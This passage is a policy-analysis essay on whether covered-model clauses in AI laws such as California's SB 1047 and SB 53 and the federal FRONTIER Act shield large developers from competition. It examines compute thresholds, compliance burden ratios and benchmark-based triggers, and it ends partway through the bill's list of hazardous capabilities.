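# Do covered-model clauses in AI law protect large developers from competition?

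## What a covered-model clause is and how a rule can favour large firms

A covered-model clause is the part of an AI law that defines which models or developers the law applies to. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules for the most powerful AI models, and each set of rules needs a way to identify them. A model that meets the definition is a covered model (called a "frontier model" in newer laws), and the company that built it must do things such as publish a safety plan or report accidents.

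Critics say that covered-model clauses, and the compliance costs that come with them, shield large developers from cheaper rivals. Defenders answer that these costs are tiny compared with the cost of building such a model, and that small firms are exempt anyway. Both arguments depend on what a law measures and on how a rule that looks neutral can favour one firm over another.

### Training, compute and benchmarks

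The models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, a computer predicts the next word fragment in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. After this long first run, developers usually do shorter ones that train the model on narrower material (fine-tuning) or reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning).

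Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that has a decimal point. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It is a total and not a speed, so a slow machine that runs for a year can reach the same count as a fast one that runs for a week. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the figure in advance:

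training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of word fragments in the training text)

The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of training text would need about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold for its heaviest duties (10^25) and below the usual American threshold (10^26).

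A benchmark measures what a finished model can do, using a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and a rule for scoring the answers. This measures what lawmakers worry about more directly than compute does, but compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to buy or rent the chips, whereas a benchmark score exists only once there is a model to test. Engineers are also more likely to agree on a count of operations than on which test best captures dangerous ability. And models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compares nine sets of rules and reports that most state bills still take their compute threshold from an executive order President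 Biden issued in 2023.

Compute remains an imperfect proxy for capability, because better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Sexton calls it a workable proxy but wants definitions that regulators can update and that are ideally based on capability. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a related complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, the first major state bill of this type. He said smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so.

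Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Because it costs money, a compute trigger selects for rich developers as well as capable models. A trigger that followed capability more closely would serve safety better, but it would be awkward for competition because it would also cover a low-cost rival that had just matched the leaders.

### Trigger, exemption and duties

Any law with a covered-model clause has three parts. The trigger is the measurable condition that brings a model or developer under the law. An exemption excuses some developers, usually because of their size. The duties are what the remaining developers must do.

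The covered-model clause in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has trained such a model or begun to.

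The bill then sorts frontier developers by size, using their gross revenue and their spending on AI over the previous 36 months. Only a "large" frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. A "very large" one must also submit to assessment by an organisation that the government has licensed for the purpose. Each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it, with stated exceptions, according to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026).

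Other laws combine these elements differently. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, pairs a compute threshold with a test of yearly revenue. SB 1047 used the cost of the training run instead of revenue. The EU AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and lets a European office designate further models individually. A high enough threshold also exempts any developer that cannot afford to reach it, even if the law doesn't mention small businesses.

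CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. The frameworks differed mostly in scope, which matters more for competition because whether a duty does harm can depend on who has to perform it.

### How a rule becomes a moat

A regulatory moat is a lasting advantage that established firms gain because a rule burdens them less than it burdens rivals or entrants. A burden that all firms bear equally is not a moat, and neither is a brief head start. Economists have described several ways a rule can create a moat, and three are relevant to AI law.

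The simplest runs through fixed compliance costs, meaning costs that do not shrink with the size of the firm or the model. A safety framework takes lawyers and engineers about as long to write for a modest developer as for a giant. Let F be the cost of compliance and B the developer's spending on the model. Then

burden ratio = F / B

The ratio falls as B grows because the same F is spread over more spending. With invented figures, a $2 million compliance bill is 10% of a $20 million project, 1% of a $200 million project and 0.1% of a $2 billion one. Some compliance costs also grow with the project, such as testing that takes longer for a bigger model. If those costs are a constant share v of spending, the ratio becomes F/B + v, and only the F/B term puts the smaller firm at a disadvantage.

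If the law exempts developers that spend less than some amount T, their burden ratio is zero, and the highest ratio any developer can face is F/T, for a firm that has just crossed the threshold. The dispute over fixed costs therefore depends on how large F and T are, and on whether any firm that matters to competition spends just above T. When the threshold is set in compute alone, T falls as compute gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halves, so does the cost of reaching 10^26 operations, and F/T doubles without any change in the law. A separate revenue or spending test prevents this by setting a minimum for T in dollars.

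F can also be compared with amounts other than spending on the model. For a young company with one model and no income, F may be trivial compared with the training budget but large compared with the cash it has left. An established developer can spread the same F over several models and years of sales.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described another mechanism in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided the measure raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals cut back their output, and the market price goes up. If the dominant firm keeps selling the same quantity q, its profit changes by

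(rise in price − rise in its own average cost) × q

which is positive whenever the price rises by more than the firm's own cost. Say a rule adds $1 per unit to the leader's costs and $4 to everyone else's, and the price rises by $2. The leader is $1 per unit better off, and its customers pay for it. Nobody has to go bankrupt. The leader also has no need to sell at a loss for a while, as it would if it tried to drive rivals out by undercutting them. This is why a company's support for a rule that costs it money proves little about its motives in either direction.

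Unlike the fixed-cost route, this one does not depend on size and can work through any duty that is harder for one way of doing business than for another. For instance, a company that runs its model only on its own servers could easily meet a duty to be able to switch off every copy, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could not. SB 1047 contained a shutdown duty that was among the most controversial parts of the bill, even though its final form covered only copies under the developer's control. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. An exemption for small developers reverses the mechanism, because the rule then raises the leader's costs but not those of its exempt rivals, and the price is unlikely to move in the leader's favour.

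The remaining route is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry gains control over the rules or the regulator and uses them for its own benefit. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). The state can do things that an industry cannot do for itself, above all keep newcomers out. A few firms with a great deal at stake will organise to get such favours, while the public mostly will not, because each favour costs each person only a little. Stigler therefore held that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He considered rules that burden an industry to be exceptions.

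The conditions Stigler described are easy to find in AI. CSIS observes that frontier development is highly concentrated and that largely the same companies, among them Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views to regulators on all the frameworks it studied. But academics and civil society groups also took part, and participation is weak evidence of control over the outcome. It also matters what the companies pushed for. CSIS reports that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lost their requirements for outside evaluation as they advanced amid industry opposition. The companies benefited from this change, but it also lowered F for every covered developer, whatever its size, and so weakened any protection from competition that the laws gave large firms.

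Regulatory capture can also happen later, when an agency fills in the details. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set the minimum content of safety frameworks and license the organisations that assess the largest developers. Some of the bill's provisions would limit the damage if that office grew too close to the industry. Assessors would have to show that they are independent of AI companies. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the office could not extend the law to smaller competitors as a favour to larger ones.

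### What the two sides claim

The strongest version of the critics' argument is that a small-firm exemption protects only firms that don't threaten the market leaders. A cheaper rival starts to threaten them when its models are good enough to take their customers, and around that time it crosses the threshold for coverage. It then faces the same documentation requirements, audits and legal risk as companies with a hundred times its revenue. Those companies already have compliance staff and influence with whoever writes the next version of the rule.

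Defenders of covered-model clauses argue that any developer who reaches the threshold has already spent so much on training that the cost of compliance is negligible by comparison. They add that all other developers are exempt from the law, which if anything gives small ones an advantage. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made the second argument in the Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. He said that by tying coverage to heavy investment in AI, the bill would let smaller innovators build technology instead of working through federal red tape.

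The two cases are partly compatible, because a law could spare thousands of start-ups and still burden the one mid-sized company that was about to catch up with the large developers. Most of the disagreement is about how many developers are near the trigger and how much they would pay to comply.

Both sides also tend to confuse two effects. A rule can leave a market with fewer competitors without favouring incumbents over entrants, and it can favour incumbents without reducing the number of competitors. For example, a duty might be so costly that the two weakest of five developers give up, one of them a newcomer and the other an old firm in decline. The market becomes more concentrated, but the rule doesn't favour incumbents, because a well-funded entrant faces the same costs as the survivors. A different law might exempt every model already on sale and apply only to new developers. That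 law favours incumbents even if all five firms stay and a sixth enters, because the sixth earns less than it would have if everyone had followed the same rule.

A new company can also be the kind of heavy spender these laws are meant to cover. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years the company had released Grok 3, which CSIS lists among the models above 10^26 operations. xAI would have gained little from a size exemption and could have absorbed a fixed cost with little harm.

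### The laws and bills

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the measures most important to the argument that is still pending. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a page from a legislation-tracking service, records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

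| Law or bill | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | Law |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Dead |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Law |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025 | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Bill in the House, under revision |

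## The SB 1047 clause on models with similar performance

SB 1047 began the American dispute over covered-model clauses, and one clause in its early drafts bore directly on competition. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that used less compute but could be expected to perform about as well. Wiener removed this similar-performance clause four months later, after critics attacked it as a trap for small developers.

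### Two ways for a model to be covered

The wording is clearest in the version of 16 April 2024. In that version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The similar-performance clause also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The comparison was to rest on benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance.

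The clause was included because training methods keep improving, which makes a fixed compute threshold a poorer guide to a model's ability each year. If the best models of 2024 needed 10^26 operations, a developer a few years later might reach the same ability with a tenth of that and have no obligations under the compute test. Wiener was concerned about models that could help someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, regardless of how many operations were used to train them.

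Several of the bill's duties began before training, so the developer had to forecast the model's performance from the compute it planned to use rather than rely on a test score. That made the clause hard to enforce against the most inventive firms. A company with an unusually efficient method would know that 10^25 operations were enough to match the leading models, but an outsider who saw only the operation count would expect an ordinary model.

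The comparison model was also hypothetical. Eric He (2024), in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, reported for Politico in March that no model above 10^26 operations was believed to exist yet. Three months later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on the bill, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of that threshold. A developer would therefore have had to compare a model it had not yet trained with one that perhaps did not exist. If several companies did exceed the threshold in 2024, the bill did not specify whether the weakest or the strongest of their models was the standard. The natural reading is that the standard was what a competent developer could achieve with that much compute, but Wiener never wrote this into the bill.

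### Where the words "in 2024" stood

The words "in 2024" moved between drafts of the bill, which changed their meaning. According to Eric He, the February draft put them in the compute test, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Read literally, that test excluded a far larger model trained in 2025, which the bill could then cover only through its clause on similar performance. The February draft also covered models that fell below the threshold but had similar general capability.

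A footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analysed the 20 March version, describes "in 2024" in the first paragraph of the definition as a drafting mistake that earlier amendments had failed to remove, and says Wiener had agreed to delete it. The committee heard the bill on 2 April. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions on 8 and 16 April. In the later one, the compute test has no date, but the similar-performance clause still has one. The footnote mentioned only the first paragraph, so the words probably stayed in the second on purpose.

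| Version (2024) | Compute test | Similar performance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Covered, with an extra route for similar general capability |
| 20 March | The same, with Wiener agreeing to delete "in 2024" | Covered |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations in any year | Covered if expected to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" |
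| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | Not covered |

### A fixed bar and a moving bar

The April text fixed the standard at 2024 performance. A model built in 2030 would still have been covered if it matched what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, however ordinary that ability had become. The effect on small developers depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, that 10^26 operations always cost $100 million, and that compliance costs a fixed $2 million. These figures are invented to show the direction of the effect.

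| Year | Compute needed to match the 2024 bar | Training cost | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million | 2% |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | 6% |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | 18% |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million | 54% |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.2 million | 162% |

Falling chip prices would speed this up. Within four years, a rule written for a few very large developers would cover projects that a small start-up could afford, and compliance would cost the start-up more than training. However, a separate provision, the limited duty exemption, would have released many of these later, comparatively weak models from most of the duties.

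Deleting the date from the similar-performance clause as well would have meant comparing models with what 10^26 operations could produce under current methods. Matching that performance with those methods takes about 10^26 operations, so the clause would have caught almost nobody except a developer whose methods were better than everyone else's.

A threshold can also move with the leading models, for instance by covering any model within a set distance of the best one on sale. The number of covered models then stays small, and old ones drop out as the leaders improve. This is easier on most small firms, but it is worse in one respect for a serious challenger, because the duties begin just as it catches up. A fixed threshold spreads the burden over many firms, most of which pose no competitive threat.

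Whether a fixed or a moving bar is better for safety depends on whether the danger a model poses changes as other models improve. Instructions for making a pathogen are as harmful in 2028 as in 2024, which favours a fixed bar. The ability to hack computer systems may matter less once defenders have stronger models than attackers do, which favours a moving one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the clause, accepted that a fixed bar might apply to many more companies by 2027, but argued that using less compute to build a model does not change what it can do.

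### Chilson's objection and Mowshowitz's reply

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the clause anti-competitive. According to Mowshowitz's account in spring 2024, Chilson argued that the clause existed to stop a smaller model with similar performance from having lower compliance costs than the big companies' models. On this view, the clause protected big companies from having to compete with small, equally good models that would otherwise be unregulated.

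Mowshowitz replied that the clause's purpose was safety. The threshold of 10^26 operations was only the best available approximation of advanced capability, so the law should cover any model with that capability, whatever it cost to train. Mowshowitz granted that regulation can help protect established companies from competition, and that this bill might do so to some extent among developers of frontier models, but expected compliance to cost those developers a small fraction of what they spent on compute.

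To test both arguments, suppose an incumbent trains a model with 10^26 operations for $100 million. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, gave that figure as the approximate price of that much compute in mid-2024. A challenger finds a better method and gets the same performance from 10^25 operations for $10 million. If compliance again costs each firm $2 million, the burden ratio is 2% for the incumbent and 20% for the more efficient challenger.

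The ratio alone doesn't show that the incumbent has gained anything, because the clause leaves the difference in cost the same as it would be with no law. With no law, the challenger spends $90 million less than the incumbent. With a law that covers both, the incumbent spends $102 million and the challenger $12 million, and the difference is still $90 million. With a law that covers only the incumbent, it grows to $92 million. So Chilson was right that the clause took an advantage away from the challenger, worth $2 million here. But that advantage would have existed only because the law burdened the incumbent and exempted its rival.

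The clause could still protect the incumbent by keeping the challenger out of the market. If the challenger expects its model to earn $11 million over its life, before training and compliance costs, the project is worth doing at a total cost of $10 million but not at $12 million. Even if the expected earnings were ample, the challenger couldn't cover a $12 million cost if investors would put up only $10 million. In either case, the fixed cost of compliance removes a competitor, and the incumbent keeps customers it would have lost. Chilson's argument therefore depends on compliance being expensive relative to what a challenger can earn or raise. A high ratio of compliance cost to training cost suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a $10 million model that performs as well as a $100 million one might earn a great deal.

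Chilson also needs a premise about safety. If the duties prevent serious harm to other people, freedom from them is an odd sort of competitive merit, like that of a factory that undercuts its neighbours because its chimney has no filter. Anyone who objects to losing that freedom has to hold either that the smaller model is less dangerous or that the duties do little to reduce the danger. Both claims are arguable, but neither follows from the fact that the rival is small.

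Mowshowitz's argument for the other side assumes that general benchmarks are a fair guide to danger and that compliance stays cheap for the challenger as well as the incumbent. The second assumption is the weak point. A developer that can spend $100 million on training can plausibly also pay for a safety plan, but the similar-performance clause existed to catch developers who had spent much less. At a tenth of the compute, compliance costs 20% as much as training, and at a hundredth it costs twice as much. The argument that compliance is cheap therefore weakens as the clause reaches models that achieve similar performance with less spending.

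Some of the bill's burdens scaled with the cost of the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes civil penalties of up to 10% of the development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If development cost is roughly training cost, the incumbent in the example risks up to $10 million for a first violation and the challenger up to $1 million, so these fines do not favour larger developers. By contrast, developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the officer who signed faced the same risk at a small company as at a large one.

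One set of duties might even have helped entrants. The bill required covered developers that sold access to their models to publish a uniform price schedule, and barred them from unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive conduct over price and access. It placed the same duties on operators of large computing clusters, so a start-up renting chips from a company with a stake in a rival model would have had some protection against a worse deal. But a cheap challenger, once covered, could no longer have used private discounts to win its first big customers.

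### The change to a $100 million test

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May with the similar-performance clause included, but Wiener removed the clause on 5 June. A covered model now had to pass the 10^26 threshold and use compute worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices at the time of training. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, describes the change as a response to industry groups, which worried that the bill would over time cover smaller models with similar general capability. Wiener said that the bill focused on well-resourced developers and left start-ups free to innovate.

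The new definition reversed the direction in which the law would change with time. Its effective threshold was

compute needed for coverage = the larger of 10^26 operations and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

When 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the two thresholds coincide. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and models trained with less than that are exempt. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024, citing a rough estimate of $70 million by Jack Clark of Anthropic. At that price, coverage would start at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The law would therefore become looser as compute got cheaper, whereas it had previously become stricter as methods improved. Exempt developers could build increasingly capable models, since $100 million would buy more operations and each operation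 would achieve more.

Later amendments let a state agency change the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. Under the Assembly committee's proposal, a new office called the Frontier Model Division could revise the compute threshold from 2027. The final bill gave the task to a different agency with the same restriction, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, which says the cost test was designed to exclude small companies. The committee thought it conceivable that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of critical harm. But if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model that cost $10 million to train would still have been exempt unless the legislature also changed the cost threshold.

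Under the committee's version, a developer could still become covered for less than $100 million by fine-tuning someone else's covered model. If it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, it became responsible for the result, whatever the fine-tuning cost. At Foley & Lardner's price, that much compute costs about $30 million. A mid-sized company building on a large open-weight model could therefore have faced the full set of duties, although most firms that adapt existing models use far less compute.

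### Critics after the amendment

The removal did not win over many of the bill's opponents. A week later, the Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) called the old standard vague and expansive but did not welcome any part of its replacement. The conservative think tank said that reporting requirements would still burden developers with "meager resources" and that the Frontier Model Division could demand compliance from companies of any size. This was mostly wrong after the amendment, because a developer with meager resources does not spend $100 million on compute for one model, and a developer that spent less had nothing to report unless fine-tuning brought it under the bill.

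Heritage also argued that a model's size or power does not make it inherently dangerous, and wanted the state to regulate particular uses instead. The amendment could not have met this objection, since anyone who holds this view has reason to reject any covered-model clause, however well it protects small firms. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* also acknowledges the $100 million threshold but objects to remaining parts of the bill, above all its limits on open-weight models and its ambiguous definition of critical harm. Even a rich developer of open-weight models might fear those limits.

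Chilson's position after the amendment is harder to reconcile with his earlier one. In June he and nine others signed a coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). They complained that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and that the Frontier Model Division would have reason to look through companies' finances to check that they were not training covered models. Both are fair objections to a cost test, and the second describes a burden that could fall on exempt firms.

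The June letter also called it "nonsensical" that one company could spend enough to be regulated in perpetuity while a competitor that trained a model six months later, at lower cost, escaped regulation entirely. The complaint in spring had been that a cheaper rival would lose the benefit of lighter compliance, whereas the June complaint was that the rival would get it. Someone who opposes all regulation of models as such can believe both, and a coalition letter need not express every signatory's exact view. But the two complaints conflict as arguments about competition, and the June one in effect concedes that the amended clause favoured the later, cheaper entrant. "In perpetuity" was also too strong for the version the Assembly committee was considering, which ended the yearly certification once the developer stopped using the model or offering it to others.

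### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised its treatment of smaller, specialised models, a criticism the June amendment had left the bill open to. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, he warned that focusing on large, expensive models would give a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation that could adapt as the technology changed.

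The similar-performance clause would have partly addressed this by covering small models with broad ability, and its coverage would have adjusted as methods improved, without any new decision by a regulator. It would have done little about specialised models. A model trained only on biological data might be dangerous in that field but do badly on general benchmarks, and so meet neither test for coverage in the April text. To cover such a model, lawmakers would need either a trigger based on particular dangerous abilities or rules about particular uses.

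Newsom preferred to look at how people use a system, and Mowshowitz answered that this cannot work for general models. Once a capable model is public, people will use it for whatever it can do, and a developer that has released the weights can no longer control its use. This argument is strong for models with broad ability but weaker against Newsom's own example of specialised models, whose likely uses are easier to predict.

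### What the removal cost and what it gained

The loss in safety comes more from developers that follow the leading companies than from the leaders themselves. If a new ability turns out to be dangerous, the companies that spend the most will probably reach it first, and the amended bill would still have covered them. Other developers would then reach it for less money. Once the cost fell below $100 million, the bill would not have required them to test for the danger or protect the model's weights from theft, even though the ability was by then known to be harmful and was spreading.

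Mowshowitz hoped that removing the clause would have little practical effect. By the time $100 million bought a given ability, someone else would have trained a bigger model, and the follower could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway by citing that model. This holds only if the bigger model had no hazardous capability. If it had one, a follower that matched it could not have used it to claim the exemption, and the similar-performance clause would have kept the follower under the law.

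The amendment's clearest benefit to entrants was certainty. A start-up no longer had to predict how its model would compare with a hypothetical one from 2024, because it could tell from its compute budget that it was exempt. The amendment also capped the burden ratio, since a developer that trained its own model could not be covered if it spent less than $100 million on compute. With compliance at $2 million, the ratio could not exceed 2%, whereas under the fixed bar it had no upper limit. A challenger planning to spend several hundred million dollars gained nothing, since both versions covered it.

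Whether dropping the clause was a good trade depends on the compliance cost, which Chilson and Mowshowitz disagreed about. If the cost was trivial even for a $10 million project, entrants gained little more than peace of mind, and the state lost its only way to keep covering equally capable models as they became cheaper to train. If the cost was large, the clause would have shut out efficient developers within a few years, and Wiener was right to drop it or at least change it. Because the clause fixed its performance bar at the 2024 level, it was more likely to shut out these developers as time passed, whatever the initial compliance cost.

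Wiener could have kept the clause and added a lower minimum training cost. With a $20 million minimum, a $2 million compliance bill could never exceed 10% of training cost. The law would still have covered a developer that matched the incumbent's performance for a quarter of its spending, but not one that did so for a tenth. Covering the second developer would require a minimum below $10 million, and the same bill could then exceed 20% of training cost.

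## One benchmark or overall performance

A law that covers models based on their capabilities needs a rule for deciding coverage from many test scores. Wiener's similar-performance clause did not specify one. A per-benchmark trigger covers a model that reaches the threshold on any one test, while an every-benchmark rule requires it to reach the threshold on all of them. An overall-performance trigger combines the scores, for instance by averaging them, and compares the result with the threshold.

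Suppose the bar is 80 out of 100 on four tests, and three developers have models with these invented scores:

| Model | Scores | Average | Any one test | Every test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 82, 84, 81, 83 | 82.5 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Specialist | 95, 40, 45, 50 | 57.5 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cheap all-rounder | 81, 79, 82, 80 | 80.5 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

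If a law covers only models that reach the threshold on every benchmark, the all-rounder is not covered because it falls one point short on one test, although it is nearly as good as the generalist. That makes the rule a poor trigger, which leaves a choice between covering models that reach the threshold on any one benchmark and covering models that reach a set overall score.

An overall score also depends on how much each test counts. The average above counts them equally. The specialist would reach 80 only if its best test counted for at least 70% of the total, and the all-rounder would fall below 80 if its weakest test counted for more than half.

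### How a per-benchmark trigger widens

Take a model that is well behind the leaders but has a 5% chance of reaching the bar on any given test, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on that kind of task. If the results are independent, then with n tests

chance of coverage = 1 − 0.95^n

This gives 5% for one test, 19% for four, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A regulator who adds tests to the list therefore brings more models under the law, even if the threshold on each test stays the same.

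Real scores are correlated, since a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too, and this lowers the figure. If scores follow bell curves and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of being covered with ten tests is about 25%. At a correlation of 0.8 it is about 15%, and if all the tests measured the same thing it would stay at 5%. But specialists' scores on different tests are the least correlated, so adding tests raises their chance of being covered faster than it does for other models.

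Adding tests makes an every-benchmark rule harder to meet. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten only about 60% of the time. Measurement error adds to the difficulty. If the generalist's scores typically vary by two points when the tests are repeated with new questions, all four stay at 80 or above in only about 53% of attempts. Its average stays above 80 in about 99% of attempts, because errors on separate tests partly cancel out.

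### The effect on specialist entrants

A start-up that can't afford to match the leaders at everything can enter the market by doing one job better than they do. A per-benchmark trigger covers its model once the model beats theirs on the benchmark for that job. If the specialist in the table cost $5 million to train and compliance costs $2 million, its burden ratio is 40%, compared with 2% for a generalist that cost $100 million to train.

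The law covers the generalist model's developer whichever tests are on the list. Adding an eleventh test costs that developer little or nothing, but may extend the law to a specialist that was about to take some of its customers. The dominant firm would then be raising a rival's costs, as Salop and Scheffman describe, at almost no cost to itself. This is a reason to be wary when a large developer recommends a longer list of tests.

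The single-benchmark trigger also gives the specialist model's developer a reason to make it worse. The developer could stay outside the law by releasing a model that scores 79 instead of 95, but customers would have paid for the lost points. Under an overall score, the developer could raise the model's best result to 100 and its average would still be below 59. The model would approach coverage only if the developer made it good at other things as well.

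A trigger based on overall performance still covers the cheap all-round model, which is the closest substitute for a large developer's general-purpose model and probably the rival that developer fears most. Chilson's complaint about smaller models with similar performance was about these all-round models, so it applies to both triggers. Using an overall score answers only the narrower objection that a performance trigger punishes firms for being good at one thing.

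### Coverage and exemption in SB 1047

Mowshowitz read the similar-performance clause as a test of overall performance. In spring 2024 he wrote that he would have considered a trigger based on any single benchmark too broad, because being good at one thing does not make a model generally dangerous. He contrasted the clause with the bill's limited duty exemption, which required a model to be inferior on all benchmarks.

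The California Legislature's text of 16 April supports him on both points. The coverage clause refers to "general performance" and to benchmarks in the plural, so on a natural reading, one high score would not have been enough. The clause judged a model by the performance one would expect from its compute, so a specialist model with a small training run and one excellent result was outside the bill. The text did not list any tests or weights, so a developer whose model resembled the all-rounder could not have determined with confidence whether the bill covered it.

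A covered model qualified for the limited duty exemption if its developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. A developer could claim the exemption before training if the planned model would have "lower performance on all benchmarks" relevant to coverage than a reference model, and no greater general capability. The reference model had to be either exempt itself or both manifestly harmless and not covered by the bill.

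This condition is a per-benchmark trigger in reverse, because a model that equals or beats the reference model on even one benchmark does not qualify for the exemption. Suppose the generalist in the table already has an exemption. The specialist is 25 points behind it on average but cannot qualify by comparison, because it leads 95 to 82 on the first test. The all-rounder cannot qualify either, because it is two points behind on average but leads 82 to 81 on the third test.

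Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who broadly supported the bill, noticed the problem in *Thoughts on SB 1047*. He wrote that the condition could be very noisy if read literally, and he suggested relaxing it. He could not tell how noisy it would be because the bill did not specify the benchmarks.

The wording would have harmed few small specialists, since only covered models needed an exemption. It mattered to a developer who used more than 10^26 operations on a model with narrow abilities. Greenblatt thought the comparison with a harmless model the bill didn't cover might suit this kind of project. But if one of the relevant benchmarks tested the model's speciality, the comparison would have failed.

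Such a developer could also test the finished model for hazardous capabilities and claim the exemption if it found none. In the March version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the developer had to submit its method and specific results with a certificate. A model that excelled only at mathematics might well have passed. But the duties to secure the model, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol began before training, so its developer would have borne much of the fixed cost before receiving the exemption.

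The comparison could have been valuable to developers behind the leaders. *Thoughts on SB 1047* predicted that perhaps three organisations would have to argue for an exemption from scratch, while everyone else would point to a stronger model that already had one. The leaders would have paid to establish that a given level of ability was safe, and their followers could have relied on that result for little more than the cost of the paperwork. Because the condition applied to all benchmarks, only followers whose models were worse on every one could have benefited.

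Wiener fixed the wording on 5 June, in the same amendment that removed the similar-performance clause. The exemption in that version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required only "equal or lesser general capability", so both the specialist and the all-rounder could have qualified by comparison with the generalist. For a hearing on 18 June, the California Legislature's Assembly committee on privacy proposed amendments that eliminated the exemption altogether. Greenblatt regretted this, saying it made the bill more costly without improving safety. Losing the exemption put followers at a competitive disadvantage, though by then the new $100 million test had left few of them under the bill.

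### When the specialist is the dangerous one

Mowshowitz's objection to per-benchmark triggers is weaker for a model trained only on biological data. Such a model could do great harm with scores like those of the specialist in the table, and a trigger based on average scores would exempt it, as the April text would have.

Lawmakers could use a per-hazard trigger, which covers a model if it reaches the bar on a test of a specified dangerous ability. This works like a per-benchmark trigger with a much shorter list of tests, so a model would not be covered for excelling at mathematics or translation. If a typical model has a 1% chance of reaching the bar on each of four hazards, its chance of being covered is at most 4%.

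SB 1047 already contained a list that could have served. It defined a hazardous capability as one that made certain harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
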